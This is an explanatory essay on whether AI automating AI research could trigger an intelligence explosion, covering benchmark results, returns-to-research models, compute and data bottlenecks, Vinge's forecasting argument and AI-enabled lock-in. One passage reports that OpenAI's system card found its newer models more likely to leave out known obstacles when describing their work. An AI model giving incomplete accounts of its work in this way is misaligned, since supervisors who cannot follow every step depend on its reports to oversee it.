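The most impressive results come from tasks where someone else has defined success. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without changing the results. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so nobody should expect a similar gain in real training. The results are still useful for comparing models with each other and with people, because they all started from the same code.

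Anthropic's experiment with automated safety researchers, described earlier as an example of a set task, also had a numerical score. The agents had to find ways for a weak model to train a stronger one. A weak supervisor makes mistakes, so the strong model tends to learn less from it than it would from correct answers. The score is the share of this loss that a method recovers:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

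The floor is how well the weak model does by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. If the floor is 60% accuracy and the ceiling is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% has recovered half of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 an hour. In the illustration, the people would have reached about 65% accuracy and the agents about 79%.

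This is strong evidence that agents can do research of this kind, but they had ten times as long as the people did, since two people working for a week put in about 80 hours. The agents could also run at the same time and share what they found, which is a real advantage of machines but makes the result less informative about whether one agent is a better researcher than one person. The agents' method also did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that companies sell. It may work mainly on small models, and a person would have had to notice that the score no longer measured what Anthropic wanted.

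### When somebody has to judge

Anthropic has also tried to test models' judgment. It looked through sessions in which its researchers used Claude on open-ended problems and picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed various models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, then decided whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. Claude Opus 4.5 made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, about five months later, did so 64% of the time.

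Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher was wrong, which made it easier for the models to win. At a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If both rates apply to Mythos Preview, it would beat the researchers at more than half of all decisions only if they chose badly at more than 68% of them. (The break-even share *x* satisfies 0.64*x* + 0.20(1 − *x*) = 0.5.) Researchers who chose badly that often would not finish much research. The improvement between the two models is still informative, because both faced the same decisions.

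Epoch AI, which unlike the companies had no model of its own to defend, tested six models on tasks its own staff do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises the November 2026 report. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, although two of them, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, had the highest scores on its general index of AI capability. Because Epoch AI studies AI and does not build it, a model could fail this test and still be good at training other models. But the test is closer to the parts of research in which a colleague has to read the result and decide whether it is good enough.

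*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes an automated AI pipeline that generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper, which passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. Workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference, and a paper may pass review without being important.

These results fit together if an agent's success depends more on whether its work can be scored than on the subject. An agent with a score can try a thousand changes and keep the ones that help, without knowing beforehand which they will be. Without a score, somebody has to judge each attempt. Training probably widens the gap between scored and unscored work, because developers train models by reinforcement learning on problems with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. It is much harder to reward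 a model for choosing a question that turns out to be worth asking.

The line between the two kinds of task is not sharp, and agents are getting better at work without a detailed specification. Anthropic says that in May 2026 Claude succeeded at 76% of its most open-ended coding tasks, up from 26% six months earlier. A Claude judge also decided which of these sessions had succeeded, so the figure has the same weakness as the index. In one case, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the single setting responsible in about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days. Nobody had told Claude how to solve the problem, but it was easy to tell when the problem was solved because the jobs stopped crashing.

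AI fails at some tasks even where success is easy to check. OpenAI has a set of bugs from its own research that experienced staff fixed, sometimes only after days of work, and GPT-6 fails to fix some of them.

### Who has the ideas

In October, Sarma and colleagues at RAND observed that no AI company systematically reports how much of its models' improvement comes from AI-generated ideas, or how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs. They think that without these figures, it is unclear how much AI is speeding up AI research.

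In OpenAI's November report, according to iXBT, the company's specialists said that the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still came mostly from people. Those who work on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, though models had helped to carry them out. Some of those who work on the first and largest stage of training had developed solutions together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said the agent had suggested important ideas. People may be too ready to credit themselves, and it is often hard to tell who first had an idea in a long exchange with a chatbot. Still, these accounts are the most direct evidence available about who is designing OpenAI's new models.

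The staff also thought they were better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them was not at all sure this advantage would last.

Anthropic argues that AI may not need to come up with ideas that change the whole field, such as the network design behind today's language models, because those ideas are years apart. In between, researchers make a system bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at most of that. This is a fair description of how AI has advanced, but seeing what breaks includes deciding which results to trust, and Anthropic lists that among the things people still do better.

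OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), released on 17 November, describes the abilities and risks of the company's latest models. It has a section on AI self-improvement, which OpenAI tracks as a danger alongside cyberattacks and biological weapons. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that reaches "High" for self-improvement. The smaller model, Sol, does not reach it. High is below "Critical", the rating OpenAI gives both models for cybersecurity.

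OpenAI assigned this rating itself, and a company has commercial reasons both to advertise a powerful research assistant and to avoid admitting to a dangerous one. The rating is consistent with OpenAI's other evidence that the system helps researchers a great deal but doesn't replace them. The same document reports that both models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. This matters for supervised design because a supervisor who can't follow every step depends on the agent's report.

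RAND found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its successors, and OpenAI's later reports are consistent with this. The finding doesn't cover undisclosed systems, so a company could be using something more advanced in private, though OpenAI and Anthropic both say that people still set the direction of their research.

### Months-long projects by mid-2028?

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that, by some tentative extrapolations, AI will complete months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They assume that METR's time horizon keeps growing at its pace since 2024, when the doubling time fell from about seven months to about three. Anthropic puts the recent doubling time at roughly four months. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic helped write the paper, so it is not independent of their companies' expectations.

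If the horizon is *h* now and doubles every *d* months, it will be *h* × 2^(*m*/*d*) after *m* months. The table shows the projected horizon for June 2028 from two starting points. The first is the 12 hours METR measured around March 2026. The second is three hours in October 2026, a rough and slightly generous reading of OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks. A week of work is 40 hours.

| Doubling time | Starting from METR's tests | Starting from OpenAI's own tasks |
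|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 years of work | 8 weeks |
| 4 months | 7 months | 2 and a half weeks |
| 7 months | 1 month | 3 days |

On METR's tests, the forecast would still come true if the doubling time lengthened to four months, but a return to seven months would make it false or nearly so. If the starting point is OpenAI's real tasks instead, only the fastest trend gets close to a project of several months.

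The second column may be too pessimistic, because OpenAI counts only the tasks that agents finish with no help at all, and its researchers may keep giving agents harder problems as they improve. Both columns may also be too optimistic, because each depends on a trend over short tasks continuing over much longer ones, and nobody has shown that it will. In a long project, unlike a string of short ones, someone has to decide after a month whether the original question still makes sense. None of the scored tests involves that decision, and people at both companies think they are still better at it than the agents.

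Even if the 50% horizon does reach several months, AI systems will still fail at about half of the tasks of that length. A company could run ten copies of a project and expect about half to succeed, if their failures are independent, but it would then have to identify the successes. This is easy if the project has a clear score. Otherwise, experienced people would have to read the results of all ten copies, or trust another AI system to do it.

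It seems plausible that by mid-2028 AI will complete some months-long projects with a fixed goal and a score, such as making a training program more efficient. The evidence is much weaker for projects in which the researcher has to work out what the goal should be.

The forecast may also be hard to check when its date arrives. To extend its measure to three-month tasks, METR would need to know how long people take to do them. Timing one person on each of a hundred such tasks would take 25 years of skilled work.

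## Whether AI that improves AI would accelerate

If AI systems could carry out months-long research projects unaided, and then took over the rest of AI R&D, progress would probably be faster than it is today. Whether it would keep getting faster, with each improvement taking less time than the last, depends on how much harder each successive improvement is to find.

### A model of research that feeds itself

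Economists study this question with a model that Charles Jones published in 1995 for research in general. Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *L* the amount of research labour. Researchers then raise efficiency at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β).

The constant δ sets how productive researchers are. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress if λ is 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.5 if λ is 0.6, because some researchers try the same ideas or wait for each other's results. The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as efficiency rises.

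Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of efficiency, δ × *L*^λ / *A*^β. With a fixed staff, every doubling of efficiency divides this rate by 2^β, so progress slows down. A company can keep the rate steady by hiring. Each time it doubles its research labour, it makes up for the added difficulty of λ/β doublings of efficiency. This ratio is the returns to research effort:

*r* = λ/β.

If AI supplies all the labour and the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *L* = *C* × *A*, where *C* is compute. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates how many AI researchers OpenAI could run. The company can generate roughly ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and in one test AI agents produced about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher a day. Dividing the first figure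 by the second gives 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate assumes that AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

Putting *C* × *A* in place of *L* gives

growth rate of efficiency = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β).

With compute held fixed, growth accelerates if λ is greater than β, that is, if *r* is above 1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. (Ord uses *r* for the exponent 1 + λ − β, which also exceeds 1 when λ exceeds β.) The table shows two cases, assuming the first doubling takes a year.

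| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.4 | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.87 | 1.07 |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 3.4 months | 22 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 5.8 years | 13.9 years |

When *r* is 1.5 here, the doubling times shrink fast enough that infinitely many of them fit into a little under eight years, which is the mathematical singularity. When *r* is 0.8, efficiency keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

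The value of *r* determines whether growth accelerates, but not how sharply. If λ were 0.06 and β were 0.04, *r* would again be 1.5, but each doubling would take almost 99% as long as the one before.

A value below 1 doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Suppose a company replaced its staff with a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same quality. With λ at 0.4, research would at first go about 16 times as fast (1,000^0.4), so a year's progress would take around three weeks. Research would then slow down, but it would return to its original pace only after efficiency had doubled about 40 times. This would be an intelligence explosion without self-sustaining acceleration. However, the model may not apply to such a large jump. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* notes that economists have checked models of this kind only against growth of a few per cent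 a year.

The model also leaves out intelligence. Ord points out that if *A* measures only efficiency, the equations describe an explosion in the amount of AI labour. Ten million copies of a mediocre researcher might never have the idea that one brilliant researcher would. He treats the model as a rough lower bound because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

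### Thorstad's objection

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad rejects the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence, and that Chalmers and its other defenders have not supplied it. He also gives reasons to expect growth to slow. Good ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and physical resources are limited. Large increases in computing power have also often produced only modest gains in performance, for example in chess.

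There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. They found the same pattern in farming and medicine.

In the model, this shows that β is above zero, but growth can still accelerate as long as β is smaller than λ. An 18-fold increase in research effort is about four doublings, and chip density doubled roughly 20 times over the same four decades, so *r* for chips was nearly 5. Progress in chips still didn't accelerate explosively, because denser chips did not supply the engineers who designed the next ones. If AI could supply the researchers, progress could accelerate rapidly even if returns diminished at the same rate.

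This seems the best answer to Thorstad, but it has limits. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as people. AI would multiply labour, and *r* for labour alone would be lower. The answer also assumes that AI can do all of the research. If people still had to do even a small part of it, *L* would no longer grow in step with *A*.

His point about performance depends on the scale. Chess programs have improved at a roughly constant rate when measured by Elo, the standard rating system. But Ord explains that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a constant rise in Elo means that the odds of beating a given opponent grow exponentially.

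Physical limits would eventually end an intelligence explosion, and the dispute is over how far away they are. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that after full automation, efficiency could rise by a factor of a million to ten thousand trillion before reaching effective limits, equivalent to 6 to 16 years of recent progress. Nobody has measured this range, but even an explosion that stopped at the lower end would be enormous.

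Thorstad is right about the burden of proof, but the evidence about ideas doesn't show that growth would fade. Whether AI that improves AI would accelerate depends on the value of *r* for AI research.

### Estimates of *r*

The main estimates come from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Using historical data from three areas of AI research, they found central values of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% ranges are wide (0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2), and only one lies entirely above 1. Ho and Whitfill warn that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

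*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates what the central values would imply. Averaged over the three areas, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. Software improvements currently double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. If AI then took over all the research and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast after about 17 months.

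The value of 1.40 for λ is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, when duplicated work would be expected to make the gain smaller. Researchers might learn a lot from each other, but the estimate might also attribute to labour some progress that had another cause. With λ capped at 1 and *r* unchanged, the tenfold speedup would take about two years. That would lead to a similar conclusion, but much depends on numbers that look suspicious on their own.

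The most likely problem is compute. AI companies bought far more of it in the same years as they hired more researchers, so some of the apparent gains from research may have come from the added compute. Some methods also help only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of compute than when they use little. If compute stopped growing, *r* would probably be lower than in the past.

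Other errors could have the opposite effect. Most estimates leave out the later stages of training and the software that lets a model use tools, where much of the recent progress has occurred. Ho and Whitfill also measured labour by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which could bias the result in either direction. Their efficiency figures are for training a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it can run a model, and nobody knows whether *r* is the same for both.

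The estimates are a good reason to take acceleration seriously. They are too uncertain to show that it would happen.

### How strong the loop is today

People still do part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the existing mix of people and AI is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Their test multiplies three quantities:

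1. how much a given increase in research effort raises efficiency
2. how much one more ECI point raises research effort
3. how many ECI points an increase in efficiency adds

If the product is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining.

For the first quantity they use 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the third they use 6.5, so a 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. They have almost no direct evidence on the second, so they calculate how large it would have to be for a rise in efficiency to lead to another of the same size. That value is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research productivity for each point. The 0.065 points would then add about 1% to research effort, which in time would add another 1% to efficiency.

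They compare two of Anthropic's models to see whether AI is near the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released together with Claude Code in February 2025. At that time AI may not have sped up engineers at all. Anthropic's staff later estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, since 1.09^16 is about 4. At that rate, a 1% improvement in efficiency leads to a further improvement of only about 0.6%, and each later round is smaller.

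In a September 2026 essay, the software engineer Ramez Naam argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger even to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would have to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

The two figures are easier to reconcile than they look, because Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. They use it to show that the loop would be too weak even with a gain that large. The fourfold figure is how much faster engineers think they work, and research as a whole speeds up less because it also has to wait for experiments. If AI had made the whole process 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast, their formula would give a shortfall of 5 to 10 times, the same as Naam's. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would put the shortfall at about 3.5 to 7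 times.

Naam also points to the gap between AI performance on benchmarks and on OpenAI's own research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's agents working without help reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. ECI scores would suggest tasks 16 times as long for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the company's models from that period.

A shortfall of several times therefore seems more likely than one of 1.7 times, but acceleration could still be near. The 9% is an average over a year and a half in which AI became much more useful. If nearly all of a fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent return would be about 19% a point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the return is probably rising and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

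The threshold is also uncertain. Another estimate they cite has efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort grew at the same rate as before, that would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, below even the average return of 9%. On the other hand, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If research effort is now growing much faster than threefold a year while efficiency isn't, the threshold is higher than 15%. Companies could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how fast their efficiency is growing and how they divide their research budgets among staff, experiments and running AI agents.

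### The time each generation takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made the AI researchers better. In practice each round of improvement takes time, and Ord argues that this generation time matters more than how much each round adds.

His clearest example comes from Solomonoff. Suppose AIs do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …, approaches four years, so in the model speed becomes infinite at four years.

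Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long to make new chips. The first five doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and 3 months, so after four years computers are 2^5, or 32, times as fast. After that, speed keeps doubling every three months, or growing 16-fold a year. This is extremely fast, but it's ordinary exponential growth and never reaches infinity.

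Ord proves that a mathematical singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and capability to grow without limit over the generations. If each generation takes at least some fixed time, even enormous gains per generation can't produce a singularity. Generation times that shrink towards zero aren't always enough. If the first generation took a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the total would still grow without limit.

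He considers it very unlikely that developers could make generation times arbitrarily short. He therefore finds it plausible that progress in an explosion would start at today's exponential rate, speed up as AI replaced people, settle at a much faster exponential rate once the generation time stopped falling, and level off near some limit.

The same reasoning makes the estimate of a tenfold speedup within 17 months less plausible. By then, efficiency would be doubling about every two weeks. If training a new model still took three months, each generation would have to be about a hundred times as efficient as the one before. Otherwise, generations would have to get much shorter, or most of the gains would have to come from changes that don't need a new model.

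*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a related result by treating an improvement like an infection. In an epidemic, the reproduction number is how many further cases each case causes. Burtsev's version compares how much an improvement raises research productivity in the next development cycle with how much harder it makes further progress. Above 1, small improvements grow from one cycle to the next, and below 1 they fade. If the number were 1.5 and a cycle took six months, an initial boost could grow by at most 50% every six months. Faster research could bring growth closer to that limit, but only a shorter cycle could raise the limit.

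In Burtsev's basic model, spending more on research speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number, so rapid progress doesn't prove that AI has begun to accelerate itself. Self-acceleration may also be too weak to notice at first. Companies can together have a reproduction number above 1 even if none of them would alone. For example, suppose each improvement at one of two companies leads to 0.6 of a further improvement there and 0.5 at the other. Each company alone has a reproduction number of 0.6, but together they have one of 1.1.

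Self-improvement would not necessarily be safe even if it didn't accelerate. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and progress then stayed at that speed, society would still have to deal with a decade of progress every year.

### Compute for experiments

AI research requires testing ideas, which takes compute. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, only 10% of the compute OpenAI spent on R&D in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments. A million AI systems doing research on the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

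How much this matters depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. The formula used earlier for AI and human programmers applies here too, with research labour and compute as the inputs. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers an elasticity of substitution, σ, of about 0.83. With equal weights on the two inputs, a thousandfold increase in researchers would then make software progress about ten times as fast, and an unlimited supply of AI researchers would make it about 30 times as fast. If σ were only 0.25, the value that Demirer and colleagues found for programming, even unlimited labour would speed up progress by no more than 26%. A compute bottleneck could therefore prevent endless acceleration but still allow an explosion, or it could prevent both.

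Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. The result depends on what counts as a useful experiment. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* explains that the limited data rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms wouldn't solve the problem in that case, because although a company could run its old experiments with less compute, its best model would also be larger in effect and need larger experiments.

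Some evidence suggests that experiments do have to grow. Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Hans Gundlach and colleagues that better algorithms raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

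The reply is that researchers already predict how large models will behave from much smaller ones, and a large AI workforce could improve these predictions. Past improvements may also have favoured large models because companies knew they would soon have more compute. Researchers with a fixed supply of compute would have more reason to look for methods that suit it. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that enough such methods exist. A company could get evidence on this by giving some teams more researchers and others more compute, then comparing their progress.

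A company could also sell its AI and use the money to buy more chips. This creates a second feedback loop, which might produce acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. But chip factories and data centres take years to build and need permission. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to at least 20 US data-centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

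### Data, stubborn tasks and long training runs

Training data could run short too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for AI that surpasses them.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by letting a model practise on tasks that a program can score, but such tasks are much more common in AI research than in medicine or management. The reply is therefore a stronger argument for acceleration in some abilities than in others. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at mathematics, programming and optimising algorithms but not at most of the work people pay for. They think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one, although a narrow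 system might discover a way of learning that helps with all kinds of work.

Some research tasks may also be hard to automate. Suppose training a model has two necessary stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced that stage's compute to almost nothing, the total would fall only by about half. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall. A stage can also be close to its limit already. If a program runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can make it at most twice as fast on that chip.

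Tasks that AI can't yet do may slow AI research, but developers can focus on whichever one is holding them back, and each better model may be able to take over more of the rest. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a theoretical result by Tom Davidson and colleagues that growth could become explosive despite such tasks if automation of both software and hardware research spreads fast enough. It also acknowledges that nobody has data on which tasks will be hard to automate or how much they would slow progress. Choosing research questions is a strong candidate for a hard task, because AI is still far behind people at it.

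Training runs are the clearest example of a step that takes time however many researchers there are. The longest take three months or more. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that better algorithms make training more efficient, so developers could keep shortening the runs. They can also improve an existing model with further training instead of starting again.

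But a company can't use the full gain from more efficient training both to shorten a run and to improve the model. If training becomes twice as efficient, a three-month run can take six weeks and produce an equally capable model, or it can still take three months and produce a better one. The company can also split the gain between the two. Further training of an existing model avoids this choice for a while, but the easy improvements may run out. Long runs therefore seriously limit how fast an explosion could go, though AI progress could still become several times as fast as it is now.

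### What researchers think

In their 2025 interviews, Field and colleagues asked 25 researchers what might limit AI's ability to automate AI research. Compute came up in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen researchers distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having them to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since an AI system can generate as many ideas as anyone wants.

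In 16 of the 25 interviews, participants expressed some doubt about explosive growth on technical grounds, but only two participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Most therefore seem to have thought that recursive improvement was possible, though many were unsure how strong it would be. Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research through gradual improvement, while academics more often thought it would take a conceptual breakthrough.

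The study is better evidence about researchers' reasons than about how many of them hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 participants through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. They also told participants that an intelligence explosion meant AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", resulting in exponential growth. But in steady exponential growth each doubling takes as long as the last, so participants who agreed that an explosion was possible may have meant different things by it.

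In a METR study from the same summer, experts and superforecasters estimated the probability of acceleration, defined as a tripling by 2029 of the growth rate of effective compute. Effective compute combines the amount of compute with the efficiency of the algorithms. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

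## How self-designing AI would affect long-run predictability

Anyone forecasting a society with self-designing AI has to predict the work of machines that may understand more than the forecaster does. Vernor Vinge, a science-fiction writer who expected such machines between 2005 and 2030, thought the future after they arrived would be largely unknowable.

### Vinge's wall

Vinge wanted to write a story about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence. *Vingean uncertainty* recounts that he once tried something similar, and the editor John Campbell replied that "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." A novelist can't give a character better ideas than the novelist can think of.

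In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that animals often adapt no faster than natural selection allows, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine the results of an action before taking it. He expected machines that ran such simulations even faster to bring about a change as great as the one from animals to people. He called this a singularity, a point where "our models must be discarded", and wrote that science-fiction writers increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". Unlike a mathematical singularity, it doesn't require anything to become infinite.

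Vernor Vinge thought machines would be hardest to imagine if their minds were better than ours as well as faster. He considered speed a lesser difficulty, since a dog's mind that ran fast enough to live a thousand years of dog life in a week still might never have a human insight.

His argument can be set out in three steps:

1. Machines more intelligent than people will cause most of the important changes in society.
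2. Nobody can predict exactly what a more intelligent mind will do, because anyone who could would be just as intelligent.
3. Therefore nobody can predict what society will be like.

Vinge himself saw the wall as only partly opaque. In the same essay, he guessed that superhuman minds would copy and merge parts of themselves. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated the idea with him by email, he restated it as a claim that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He thought the most likely outcome was a very rapid takeoff, and the next most likely was no singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage complex software. The economist Robin Hanson complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that superhuman minds would bring big changes. This weaker claim is easier to defend, but it no longer implies that forecasting is impossible.

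### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Chess is a good test of the argument because machines already play it better than people. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Its programmers therefore could not predict its every move. They could still predict that it would try to win, and the stronger they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed.

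*Vingean uncertainty* makes the point more precise with a chess example. Suppose Deep Blue has 20 legal moves and its human opponent, who has no idea which it will choose, gives each a 5% chance. Now replace Deep Blue with a program that picks moves at random, using her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move stays the same, but she should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the random program. A surprising move by Deep Blue probably has a strength she missed, whereas one by the random program is probably a blunder.

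Not knowing the moves is therefore compatible with knowing the result, and step 3 of Vinge's argument does not follow from step 2.

We can forecast that Deep Blue will beat a person at chess because Deep Blue's goal is known and the rules don't change during the game. Developers can't yet be sure what objectives an AI system has learned in training, and a society has no fixed rules. A society would also contain many AI systems with different owners and purposes, and knowing that Deep Blue will beat a person isn't enough to predict which of two Deep Blues will win.

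Some forecasts require little knowledge of the AI system involved. *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of people finding a huge alien machine. They might guess from its superconducting cables that it moves electrical power efficiently, without knowing what the power is for. Similarly, AI systems with almost any goal would need energy and materials. Hal Finney, one of Vinge's correspondents, observed that butterflies understand nothing about human society but avoid large animals, which sometimes keeps people from catching them.

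Vinge's argument gives strong reason to doubt detailed forecasts of inventions, institutions and daily life, which are most of what people want to know about the 2120s. People would be like a butterfly whose instincts cannot help it foresee that a car park will be built on its meadow. They could still make broad forecasts about physical limits, the need for resources and who would win a contest between unequal sides.

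Self-design would make AI's long-run effects harder to predict. An AI that builds a more capable successor can't predict that successor's exact choices. After several generations, the people who designed the first system would have to rely on a series of AI designers, none of which could fully foresee what its successor would do.

### Measuring the horizon in change

Another proposal is that forecasts fail after a certain amount of change, however many years that takes. If world output is a fair measure of change, the useful forecast horizon for a given topic is roughly inversely proportional to the growth rate. Growth ten times as fast would shorten a horizon of a few decades to a few years.

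Suppose that forecasts about work are useful for 30 years when the economy grows at 3% a year. Output grows by a factor of about 2.43 in that time. If forecasts always stop being useful after that much growth, they are useful for ln(2.43)/ln(1 + *g*) years when the annual growth rate is *g*.

| Yearly growth | Useful horizon |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 887 years |
| 1% | 89 years |
| 3% | 30 years |
| 10% | 9 years |
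| 30% | 3.4 years |

The growth rate may also change after a forecast. If growth stayed at 3% for ten years and AI then raised it to 30%, the original forecast would be useful for only about 12 years. Nobody could have known this when making the forecast, so uncertainty about whether AI will accelerate also makes it uncertain how long a forecast will stay useful.

The proposal explains why an explosion in AI progress would damage forecasts that would survive ordinary progress, but the first row of the table suggests that the proposal is flawed. People in a farming society with almost no growth still could not foresee the next nine centuries. Plagues, conquests and new religions can transform a society without making it much richer. Output can also grow a lot while some parts of life barely change, for example if robots build enormous data centres that few people ever see.

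The rule therefore assumes that social change keeps pace with output, and that forecasting errors depend on how much changes rather than how much time passes. Researchers could test the second assumption by comparing old forecasts about fast-growing countries with old forecasts about stagnant ones. That assumption is clearly false for some subjects, since faster growth would not make it harder to predict an eclipse or the maximum number of 90-year-olds in 2110. For technology and work, the rule is rough but seems more reasonable than counting years alone.

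### A future that stops changing

Advanced AI could also make the future more predictable, if it allowed somebody to stop society from changing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI able to do every task as well and as cheaply as people would make this possible. Their argument has three premises:

1. People could store a detailed record of an institution's values and preserve it without errors.
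2. They could build AI systems that keep acting on those values.
3. If the institution dominated the world, it could protect itself from disasters, rebels and rivals.

If all three are true, an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years and perhaps trillions.

There is little doubt that an institution could store a record reliably. Suppose it keeps nine copies, each with a 1% chance of damage in a year, and every year restores the damaged copies from the majority. The majority would be wrong only if at least five copies were damaged in the same year, which has a chance of about one in 80 million. This assumes that the failures are independent, so the institution would have to keep the copies in different places. Otherwise, a meteor that hit one building could destroy them all.

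Premise 2 is harder to establish, as Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen set of values, and a system that keeps learning might drift away from them. They suggest that the institution could start up an unchanged copy of the original AI whenever it faced a difficult decision, or ask many copies and follow the majority. It could also forbid the AI from pursuing any line of thought that might change the AI's values, even if this halted philosophy and science.

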